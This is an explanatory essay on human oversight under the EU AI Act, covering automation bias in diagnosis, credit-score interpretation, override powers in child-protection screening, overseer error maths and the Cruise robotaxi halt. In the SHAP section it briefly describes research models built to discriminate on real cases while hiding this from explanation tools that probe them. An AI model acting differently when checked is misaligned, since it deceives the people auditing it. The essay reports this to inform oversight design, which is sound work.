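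The cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the comparison did not include specialist teams or measure patient outcomes. A hospital study is planned. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency patients. A doctor who rejected such a system's advice on principle would make many more mistakes.

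Doctors sometimes override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics, which says the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than the doctors did. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that where the AI was better than the people, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone.

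The aim should therefore be for doctors to accept the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and a provider has to measure how often they do each. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases. If a prompt leads doctors to correct two of the five errors but also to reject three correct answers, it causes more errors than it prevents.

This favours countermeasures specific to the case over general warnings to be sceptical. The software can prompt a second reading when the radiologist and the system disagree, or display a warning for a type of image on which it has often failed. It can also show the doctor which facts the diagnosis depends on, so that she can check them with the patient. In the Microsoft simulation, all the information came from the case file, but a doctor on a ward can notice that the file is wrong.

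She can do this only if she keeps her own skills. Medical Economics reports signs of deskilling among endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. A provider of mammogram software could include a mode in which radiologists read a small share of cases unaided before the system checks their readings. This would give the radiologists practice and the hospital a current measure of how well they read without the software.

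## A credit score and the tools for interpreting it

A loan officer who doubts a credit score can't check it the way a radiologist can check software by looking at the mammogram again, because the event the score predicts hasn't happened yet. The officer therefore has to know exactly what the score means, and Article 14(4)(c) makes the provider responsible for enabling her to interpret it correctly.

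Suppose a bank uses software that scores applicants for consumer loans. The average applicant gets 600 points, and more points mean less risk. One applicant gets 596, which the software translates into an 8% probability of default. The bank normally refuses anyone above 7%.

An AI system intended to establish a person's credit score is high-risk under Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Software intended only for pricing loans or mainly for detecting fraud falls outside this category.

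### What the number means

The officer first needs to know which event the score predicts. "Default" could mean that a borrower falls 90 days behind within a year of receiving the loan, or that he never repays it. If the loan runs for five years, a one-year figure leaves out most of the term.

She also needs to know that the 8% is the predicted default rate among people like the applicant, who will himself either default or not. In its judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, explained that scoring places a person in a group with comparable characteristics, on the assumption that he will behave as its members did.

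The figure is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among people given the same probability of default, the share who later default matches that probability. To check this, the provider could take 1,000 past borrowers to whom the model gave an 8% probability and count the defaults. About 80 defaults would be a good match. If 120 borrowers defaulted, the true risk was 50% higher than the model predicted.

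A model can rank applicants well and still be badly calibrated. If the provider halved every probability, the order of the applicants would stay the same, and so would the AUROC, the measure of ranking from the sepsis case. Calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a model that gave every applicant the bank's average default rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish between them. *CredWise* (2026), a research prototype for lending decisions, was designed on the principle that a system needs both good ranking and well-calibrated probabilities.

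Errors for different groups can also cancel out. Suppose a fifth of the applicants with a predicted default risk of 8% are self-employed. If 12% of them default and 7% of the others do, the overall rate is exactly 8%, but the prediction for self-employed applicants is a third too low. The provider should therefore check calibration for subgroups as well, but it can only use data on people who received loans, since nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

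The officer should also see how uncertain the 8% is. If it comes from 200 similar borrowers, 16 of whom defaulted, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 13%, so the applicant may well belong on the other side of the bank's limit. With 20,000 borrowers, the range would be less than one percentage point wide, though neither range accounts for a possible recession.

The score doesn't show how much the bank would lose if the applicant defaulted, or whether he could repay only by cutting back on food and heating. It also doesn't show whether 8% is too high, because the bank chose the limit. A provider could put most of this on the screen in three lines: "About 8 in 100 similar borrowers fell 90 days behind within a year. This estimate is based on 200 borrowers; the true figure is probably between 5 and 13. The score does not assess whether the applicant can afford the repayments."

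### Shapley values

None of this explains why the applicant got 596. A common tool for that is SHAP, which divides the difference between his score and a base score among the model's inputs, or features. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members.

In a simplified example, the model has only two features, income and debt, and the base score is the average of 600. The applicant's income alone adds 10 points, his debt alone subtracts 20, and both together subtract 4. The separate effects sum to −10, so debt evidently lowers the score less when income is high. The Shapley method adds the features in every possible order, measures how much each one changes the score when added, and averages those changes for each feature.

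| Order | Income's effect | Debt's effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | +10 | −14 | −4 |
| Debt first | +16 | −20 | −4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +13 | −17 | −4 |

The general formula for the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of features, S is any set of features without i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score relative to the base when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in score from adding i to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and Σ adds the results for every possible S. With two features, each fraction is ½. Income's share is ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (−4 + 20) = +13, and debt's is ½ × (−20 − 0) + ½ × (−4 − 10) = −17.

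The shares always add up to the difference between the base and the final score, which makes them easy to draw as a chart. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) contains such a chart for a refused applicant. The score starts at 0.7, the average value for "good credit", and the features lower it to 0.32.

The officer can easily misread such a chart by taking each feature's share as the change in score if that feature were removed. Income has a share of +13, but the table shows that the applicant would lose 16 points without his income. Debt has a share of -17, but he would gain 14 points without his debt. A tool that measured each feature by the effect of removing it would therefore rank income as the larger factor, whereas the Shapley values rank debt as the larger one. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular explanation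 methods often disagree in this way and that practitioners mostly have no principled way to choose between them. A provider should therefore choose its method before it sees which one makes the product look better, and name that method in the instructions for use.

A second problem is that the model can't calculate a score without a value for debt. SHAP software commonly fills the gap with values from other applicants, which can produce people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated in real cases but not when they detected artificial ones, and the explanations pointed to innocent features. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) warns of "fairwashing", where explanation tools wrongly indicate that a biased model is unbiased.

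An explanation can differ from what the model computed even when no one intends to deceive. Twenty features can form more than a million possible sets, so software often estimates each feature's share from a sample. Some providers may also want a language model to turn the chart into sentences. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested this on credit-risk models and found that the language models' explanations generally matched the reference explanations poorly unless the researchers supplied the correct ranking of features.

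### Counterfactuals, scorecards and confidence displays

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "With €150 less in monthly debt repayments, the applicant would have met the bank's limit." The software searches for the smallest change that moves the score across the limit. Someone has to define "smallest", because €150 and a year of employment have no common unit. Someone also has to exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

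This can help the officer see how close a case is to the cutoff. If a difference of €10 would reverse the result, the applicant deserves a closer look. The officer may also want to test her own changes. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes a loan-approval experiment in which participants could use a "what if" function to enter new values and see the new prediction. With a similar function, an officer who suspects that the data still include a repaid loan could remove it and see whether the result changes.

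But there are usually many counterfactuals for the same refusal, and the one on the screen may make debt look like the only problem when a longer employment record would have helped just as much. The counterfactual also describes only the model. If the applicant closes a credit card to reduce his debt, he may shorten his credit history and lose points elsewhere, and by the time he applies again, the bank may have a new model.

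Some models need no separate explanation tool. Banks have long used scorecards, which assign points for each range of income, debt and other factors, then add them up. The officer can check the sum herself, and the explanation can't differ from the computation because they are the same thing. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones, and that on structured data they are often as accurate or nearly so.

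Scorecards can mislead too. Nobody can take in 200 rows of points, and one of the rows may be a score from another company's opaque model. A feature with few points may still be important if a related feature already covers most of its effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

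Confidence displays are the simplest tool. If "confidence 92%" appears next to a recommendation to lend, it may only be another way of writing an 8% probability of default, but an officer could take it for additional evidence. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. High confidence significantly increased their reliance on the AI and reduced their mental effort. That is useful if the confidence is calibrated, but otherwise the display discourages people from thinking about cases in which the model's confidence is high and its prediction is wrong.

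### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In an influential 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They had help from an AI about as accurate as they were, which judged 84% of the reviews and answered 65% of the test questions correctly. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

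Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did help under some conditions. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation was a highlighted route, participants accepted fewer wrong answers, because following the route took much less effort than solving the maze. The advantage disappeared in easy mazes or when the explanation was laborious to check. This difference in effort may also explain Bansal's result. Highlighted words in a beer review save little work, since the participant still has to read the review to know whether the AI is right.

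Newer experiments mostly confirm that explanations increase agreement with the AI more reliably than they improve judgement. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, explanations based on each feature's contribution did not make decisions more accurate than other forms of AI help. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. They increased reliance on the AI mainly when its prediction was correct, so the result is not good evidence that they help people catch errors.

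*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured "appropriate reliance", meaning following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points when participants received one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they received separate advice for each type of data. However, the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, people can improve on this measure just by agreeing with it more often.

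Persuasive text may be worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models increased reliance on the AI, and much of the increase came from cases where its prediction was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation, but a provider should still be wary of explanations that sound written to persuade.

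*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that designers should match the form of support to the task. For instance, a person can follow a logical argument and find the faulty step, but checking a description of a picture is much harder without examining the picture.

People may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the studies from the review by Vaccaro and colleagues discussed in the mammogram case. It compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. With explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure included zero.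 Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

Loan officers get poor feedback in normal work. A default appears months or years after the decision, and the officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A provider could add a practice mode with old loans, in which the officer sees the explanation, makes a decision and then learns what happened. The old loans would cover only people the bank lent to, so she would learn little about mistaken refusals.

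The provider can also design explanations to make checking easier. "Debt: −17" gives the officer nothing to check. If the screen adds that the debt is a €14,000 car loan that the credit register last updated in March, she can compare it with the applicant's bank statements and may find that he paid it off in May. But she cannot tell from one file whether a €14,000 debt should lower the score by 17 points. Explanations are therefore better for finding wrong facts about an applicant than for finding faults in the model, which usually show up only in data on many borrowers.

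### What the applicant is owed

The refused applicant also has a right to an explanation afterwards, so that he can understand the refusal and challenge it. The officer needs hers before the decision, to judge how far to rely on the score. Two CJEU rulings under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, set out much of what the applicant can expect.

In the first case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency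 would not have to explain the score and the lender generally couldn't. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, and under the main exceptions the person can demand human intervention.

The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A loan officer who nearly always follows the score therefore does little to take the score outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. If the tools help her recognise unreliable scores and she does depart from them, the bank has a better argument that it doesn't draw strongly on the score. The bank would need a log of her decisions to prove this.

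In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22), the CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. But the Court accepted that it could be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is in essence a counterfactual.

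The company can't refuse disclosure just by invoking trade secrets. It must give the supervisory authority or the court the information it considers secret, and that body decides how much the applicant may see. The words "actually applied" could cause difficulties for providers whose explanation tools only approximate the model. If the explanation cites debt but the model relied on something else, it is hard to see how the explanation meets the Court's test, however clear it is.

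Article 86 of the AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. A person who considers that a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system has significantly harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so in credit cases the GDPR will often apply instead. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

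The bank owes the applicant this explanation, but usually only the provider can build the function that produces it. A single screen would serve neither the applicant nor the officer well, because they need different information. The applicant can use the sentence about €150 less in monthly repayments, while the officer also needs to know that the score is based on only 200 borrowers and that the debt data are nine months old.

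### Does point (c) require an explainable model?

On a demanding reading of point (c), providers of credit-scoring systems must use models that people can understand. The argument is that nobody can "correctly interpret" a score without knowing how it was produced, and that tools such as SHAP can explain this incorrectly. Article 13(1) also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. If a scorecard is nearly as accurate as an opaque model, the provider has little reason to choose the opaque one.

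The more modest reading is that the provider must supply a usable aid to interpretation, such as a clear scale, a margin of error and, where a sound method exists, an explanation. Point (c) supports this because it refers to interpreting the output, not the model, and mentions the available tools only as an example of what to take into account. Under Article 13(3), the instructions for use must describe a system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", so the legislators apparently expected some high-risk systems to lack that ability. Teodorescu and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't explicitly mention explainable AI, and criticize it for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. That vagueness makes it hard to derive a ban on opaque models from a single phrase.

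The modest reading is the better one, but it still requires the aid to lead to a correct interpretation. A chart that officers regularly misread would therefore fall short of point (c), even if the Act didn't require a chart. The provider can test this cheaply by showing 20 officers the applicant's screen and asking how many of 100 similar borrowers would default, how certain that figure is, and what would happen to the score if the debt disappeared. If most of them answer "17 points" to the last question, the provider should change the screen.

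## Child-protection call screening and the power to override or reverse

A loan officer who finds an outdated debt in a file still needs a way to act on it. Article 14(4)(d) covers this step with the power not to use the system and the powers to disregard, override or reverse its output. Researchers have difficulty studying how well people use such powers because they rarely know which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a study possible.

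### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The county's hotline takes calls from people who suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, that is, send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given workers a score from 1 to 20. One of its models estimates the risk that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the risk of a further call about the child. Workers see the highest score for any child in the case. If a placement score reaches 18, the case is labelled "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

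The AI Act does not apply in Pennsylvania, so the case is evidence only of how people use an override. Annex III has no specific entry for child protection, so a similar tool might not be high-risk even in the EU.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, including parts of families' welfare history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Its data cover 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including 19 months before the launch. They exclude calls the county must investigate by law and calls about families already under investigation.

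| Cases after the launch | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a shown score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers rejected 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels. The second figure includes the wrong labels, so the rate for correct labels must be somewhat below 34%. The difference is modest, and workers still followed most of the wrong labels.

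Call screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The results of investigations supported their decisions. In the 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

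"Wrong" here means that the score differed from what the tool would have shown with correct data, not that it mispredicted what happened to the child. The recalculation also used records that may have changed since the call, for example by naming a different perpetrator, so it could slightly overstate how well workers spotted wrong scores at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

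The workers did take the tool into account. After its launch, they screened in 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%. The researchers think the workers succeeded mainly because they had other information. Workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family in the county's own records, where the history was correct. They had also learned to decide without a score. It is unclear whether people hired after the launch would do as well, which is a worry for any provider whose customers will eventually have no staff who have worked without the tool.

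Later research on the tool had similar results. Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and found that the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in, which workers reduced to 9 points. The workers' effect on accuracy was less clear. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed call workers and found that their reliance on the score depended on what they knew about a case beyond the model's data, but also on pressure from their organisation.

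### Why Polish clerks rarely changed the result

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. It awarded points for 24 pieces of information, and the profile determined what help a person could get. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by a Berlin research institute, a third of the unemployed ended up in profile III. People in that group had no right to take part in any of the regular programmes, and the special programmes still open to them were hardly available. Clerks had the final say, but they changed fewer than 4% of profiles. (The system predates the Act, and a fixed points formula might not count as AI under it anyway.)

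| | Allegheny | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the output | One input to a decision the worker makes | The decision itself, unless the clerk changes it |
| Other information | The call and the county's records | Mainly an interview that follows the software's questions |
| Extra work to disagree | Supervisor's approval, for the mandatory label only | A justification |
| Workplace | Staff experienced in deciding without the tool | Heavy workloads, little training, unclear guidelines |

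The extra work cannot be the whole explanation, because Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval and still rejected a third of the mandatory labels. Independent information probably mattered more. A Polish clerk had typed in many of the answers herself and did not know how many points each was worth, because the ministry kept the scoring secret. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes selection rules hidden in an algorithm drawn up by unknown experts. A clerk who can see neither a mistake in the inputs nor how the formula used them would struggle to dispute the result.

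EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, groups the influences on clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A provider controls only the technology, so it cannot stop a manager from banning changes. It can, however, report each office's rate of changes, so that an office with none in six months attracts attention.

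The two override rates are not directly comparable because the Allegheny figure covers only the highest-risk label, while the Polish one covers everyone. The Polish figure also excludes informal resistance. HIIG reports that some clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, but others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, which they could do by entering different answers. This workaround helps the unemployed person but corrupts the data. If a provider finds staff gaming the inputs, its official override is probably too hard to use.

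### Four powers over one decision

Suppose a provider builds a call-screening tool for a European authority and must comply with Article 14. A decision goes through several stages, and the overseer needs a different power at each one.

| State of the decision | Power | What the provider builds |
|---|---|---|
| No output yet | Not using the system | A way to finish the case without a score |
| Proposed | Disregarding | A decision screen with no preselected answer |
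| Proposed or confirmed | Overriding | A human decision that later automatic runs cannot replace |
| Executed | Reversing | A counter-step for each effect |
| Passed to other systems | Reversing | Corrections, with proof that they arrived |

The power not to use the system is the easiest to overlook. If a family has just arrived from abroad, for example, a low score may reflect only a lack of records. The worker should be able to decline the score before she sees it, because she can't forget it afterwards. A declined score must not affect the case in other ways, for instance by moving it down her queue. Allegheny's tool shows no score when it has too little information, which was the case for 7.5% of calls, but point (d) also lets the overseer decide not to use the system.

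Whether a worker disregards or overrides an output depends on whether the output triggers anything by itself. A score of 14 triggers nothing, so a worker who decides on the basis of the call alone has disregarded it. A "mandatory" label does trigger something, so to override it she has to replace it with her own decision. That decision also has to last, because she has not overridden the label if the software restores it when it recalculates all scores overnight.

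Accepting and rejecting a proposal should take about the same effort. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes four screens and a written justification, a busy worker has a reason to accept that is unrelated to the child. The provider could ask for a brief reason in both cases, chosen from a short list with space for a comment, because workers who must write a long explanation soon enter phrases such as "see file". The recorded reasons can also reveal problems that affect many cases. Thirty overrides in one week marked "family history missing" would have led the provider straight to Allegheny's zeros.

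Some decisions need extra steps, which the provider should tie to the dangerous outcome rather than to disagreement with the tool. For example, a rule that two people must approve closing any call about a baby applies whether the tool or the worker suggested closing it. Allegheny's rule, by contrast, requires workers to involve a supervisor only when they depart from the tool's label.

The provider can build in a delay between the confirmation of a decision and its execution. If a worker closes a call at four in the afternoon, the software could keep the file open until noon the next day, in case a teacher phones with new information. A visit to a child in immediate danger cannot wait, so the delay has to depend on the type of decision. It also has to include hours when somebody is at work, because a six-hour delay that starts at midnight would end before anyone arrived to reverse the decision.

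### Undoing a decision that has taken effect

Once the authority has acted on a decision, reversing it requires offsetting its effects as well as restoring the old value in the database. Software engineers handle a similar problem by pairing each step in a process with a compensating action. The screening tool's provider would list every effect of a decision with an action to offset it, such as cancelling the visit, sending the family a second letter or withdrawing the alert. The original entry should remain in the log, marked as cancelled, because deleting it would also delete the evidence of the mistake.

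Effects in other organisations' systems are harder to undo. Suppose the tool has already sent an alert to the child's school. The alert needs an identification number, and the software needs a list of its recipients. A correction can then state which message it replaces, what was wrong and what is now right. The authority should also ask the school to confirm that it has updated its file and reviewed any decisions it made because of the alert. If the school doesn't confirm within two days, somebody has to phone it. Article 19 of the GDPR already requires the organisation responsible for personal data to tell recipients about corrections and erasures, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Few authorities could do this reliably without software that records the recipients.

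The tool itself may be one of the downstream systems. Allegheny's models use a family's past contacts with child welfare as inputs, so a mistaken investigation could raise the family's next score. A full reversal would have to exclude that investigation from later scores.

Britain's 2020 exam results show how quickly an output can become hard to reverse. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, as EDPS recounts. The government abandoned the A-level grades four days after publishing them. By then, universities had filled places on some courses, and some students with restored grades had to wait a year. A pause between issuing the grades and allocating the places would have helped those students more than any ability to reverse the grades afterwards.

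A fault like Allegheny's also affects many decisions at once, so the provider needs a function that finds every case decided with the faulty inputs and returns it to a person for review. This works only if the log contains the inputs, the software version, the score the worker saw, her decision, her reason and the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault afterwards, so they depended on a record of the scores that workers had seen. Routinely comparing logged inputs with the source records might have revealed the zeros much earlier.

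Some effects cannot be undone, such as a night in foster care or an interview that left a child frightened of her parents. The provider therefore has to design the system so that a person must confirm such a step before it happens. If the design instead lets the software trigger an irreversible step automatically, the provider has itself made reversal impossible. Arguing that point (d) cannot demand the impossible, or relying on the words "appropriate and proportionate", then looks like a weak defence.

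### When overruling the system reduces errors

An override function can also make results worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. People can take over when a system fails, detect its errors, or correct its errors while leaving its good outputs alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. The third requires attention to the mistakes that overseers introduce.

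Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators, offers a way to count an overseer's correct and mistaken overrides. The "signal" is an error by the system, so overturning a wrong output is a hit and overturning a correct one is a false alarm. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. The overseer corrects 60% of the errors but also overturns 4% of the correct outputs.

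| | System wrong | System right |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer overturns | 300 errors corrected | 380 new errors |
| Overseer accepts | 200 errors remain | 9,120 correct |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |

The final number of errors is 580, which is 80 more than without the overseer. She is 15 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one, but there are 19 times as many correct outputs, so she introduces more errors than she corrects.

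To find the break-even point, let e be the system's error rate, h the share of errors the overseer corrects and f the share of correct outputs she overturns. For each case, she removes e × h errors on average and adds (1 − e) × f. Oversight reduces errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f, or equivalently h ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e.

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. An overseer who catches 60% of errors must therefore wrongly overturn fewer than about 3.2% of correct outputs. If she wrongly overturns 4%, she has to catch more than 76% of errors. By the same formula, an overseer who catches 60% and wrongly overturns 4% is useful only when the system's error rate is above f ÷ (h + f) = 0.04 ÷ 0.64 = 6.25%. As a system improves, an overseer whose skills stay the same can therefore start to add more errors than she removes.

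She may be able to reduce errors by overriding less readily, even if her judgement doesn't improve. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, called d′, from the level of suspicion at which they act. In the standard version, d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. For this overseer, d′ is 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.0. If she becomes more cautious and overturns only 1% of correct outputs, the same d′ implies that she will still catch about 37% of errors. She then corrects 185 errors and adds 95, so the total falls to 410. The provider can encourage this caution by telling overseers how often past overrides were right, and for which types of case.

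The formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, she corrects 300 errors and adds 380, so oversight is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than about 1.27 times as harmful as those she adds. In child protection, leaving a child with a violent parent can be far worse than an unnecessary visit, though the visit can also do harm. The formula also assumes that she replaces a wrong output with the right one. That assumption is safe for a yes-or-no decision, but an official who notices that an aid amount is wrong may well enter another wrong amount.

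A provider cannot calculate h and f from a log of overrides, because the log doesn't show who was right. It needs experts to review a random sample of both accepted and overturned outputs, or it needs test cases with known answers. Even then, someone has to define a correct output. In Allegheny, screening out a correctly labeled case is not necessarily a mistake. The score estimates long-term risk from records, while the worker also has to consider what the caller said and whether the county has anyone to send. Counting every departure from a correct score as a false alarm would therefore treat some sound decisions as errors.

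### Overseers with biases of their own

An overseer who is able to correct errors must also want to correct the right ones. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that 528 people first played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much borrowed money to return, which stood in for repaying a loan.

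The researchers trained two kinds of system on the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind used neither. The professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a generic system, advice from a fair system or no advice. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they had chosen performed.

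Participants were equally likely to follow fair and discriminatory advice, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The interface does not explain this result either, because overriding the advice took no more effort than following it. Making overrides equally easy removes one obstacle but does not give people a reason to override.

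The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before making their choices, German participants tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italian participants tended to say they preferred Italian ones. Some participants overrode fair recommendations in line with their own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. These were short online tasks with small payments, so the results may not match behaviour in a real hiring round, where a rejected applicant can sue. But the results undermine the assumption that errors by the system and errors by the overseer will cancel each other out.

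A provider should therefore remove discrimination from the system before relying on anyone to catch it. As in the sepsis case, a second overseer can watch the overall pattern, using figures on the recommendations and overrides for each group, as far as data protection law allows. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. If the man is chosen over the woman in 70 of 100 similar pairs, the pattern deserves an investigation, even though one such choice proves nothing.

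EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are consistent with that finding. Under them, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class, even if that person has full power to overturn the output. Bauer describes a less strict rule, under which adding a person does not change the classification if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

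The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only minor tasks, such as sorting documents, and the person's role can help show that a task is minor. But under the draft, a system that recommends an outcome in a specific case does not count as preparatory, and one that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The provider of an AI-based successor to the Polish software would therefore have to show that a clerk can change the profile in practice, and could not avoid Article 14 by pointing out that she is allowed to.

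## A robotaxi accident and the design of a safe halt

Overriding individual outputs doesn't help much when a malfunctioning system keeps producing more of them. For that situation, Article 14(4)(e) requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. A 2023 robotaxi accident in San Francisco shows why the provider must work out the safe state before building the button. The AI Act did not apply to the car, so the accident is only engineering evidence.

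### Nine seconds in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them crossed an intersection beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a woman who had stopped on the crosswalk and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which was empty. The robotaxi braked but struck her at about 30 km/h.

Cruise (2024) gave a Californian regulator two commissioned reports on the accident, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines.

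| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision but places it at the side of the car |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect by video and audio |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a fault mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about six metres further on |

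She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred. A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. It therefore chose the milder response of driving to the edge of the outermost lane and stopping there. The car was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

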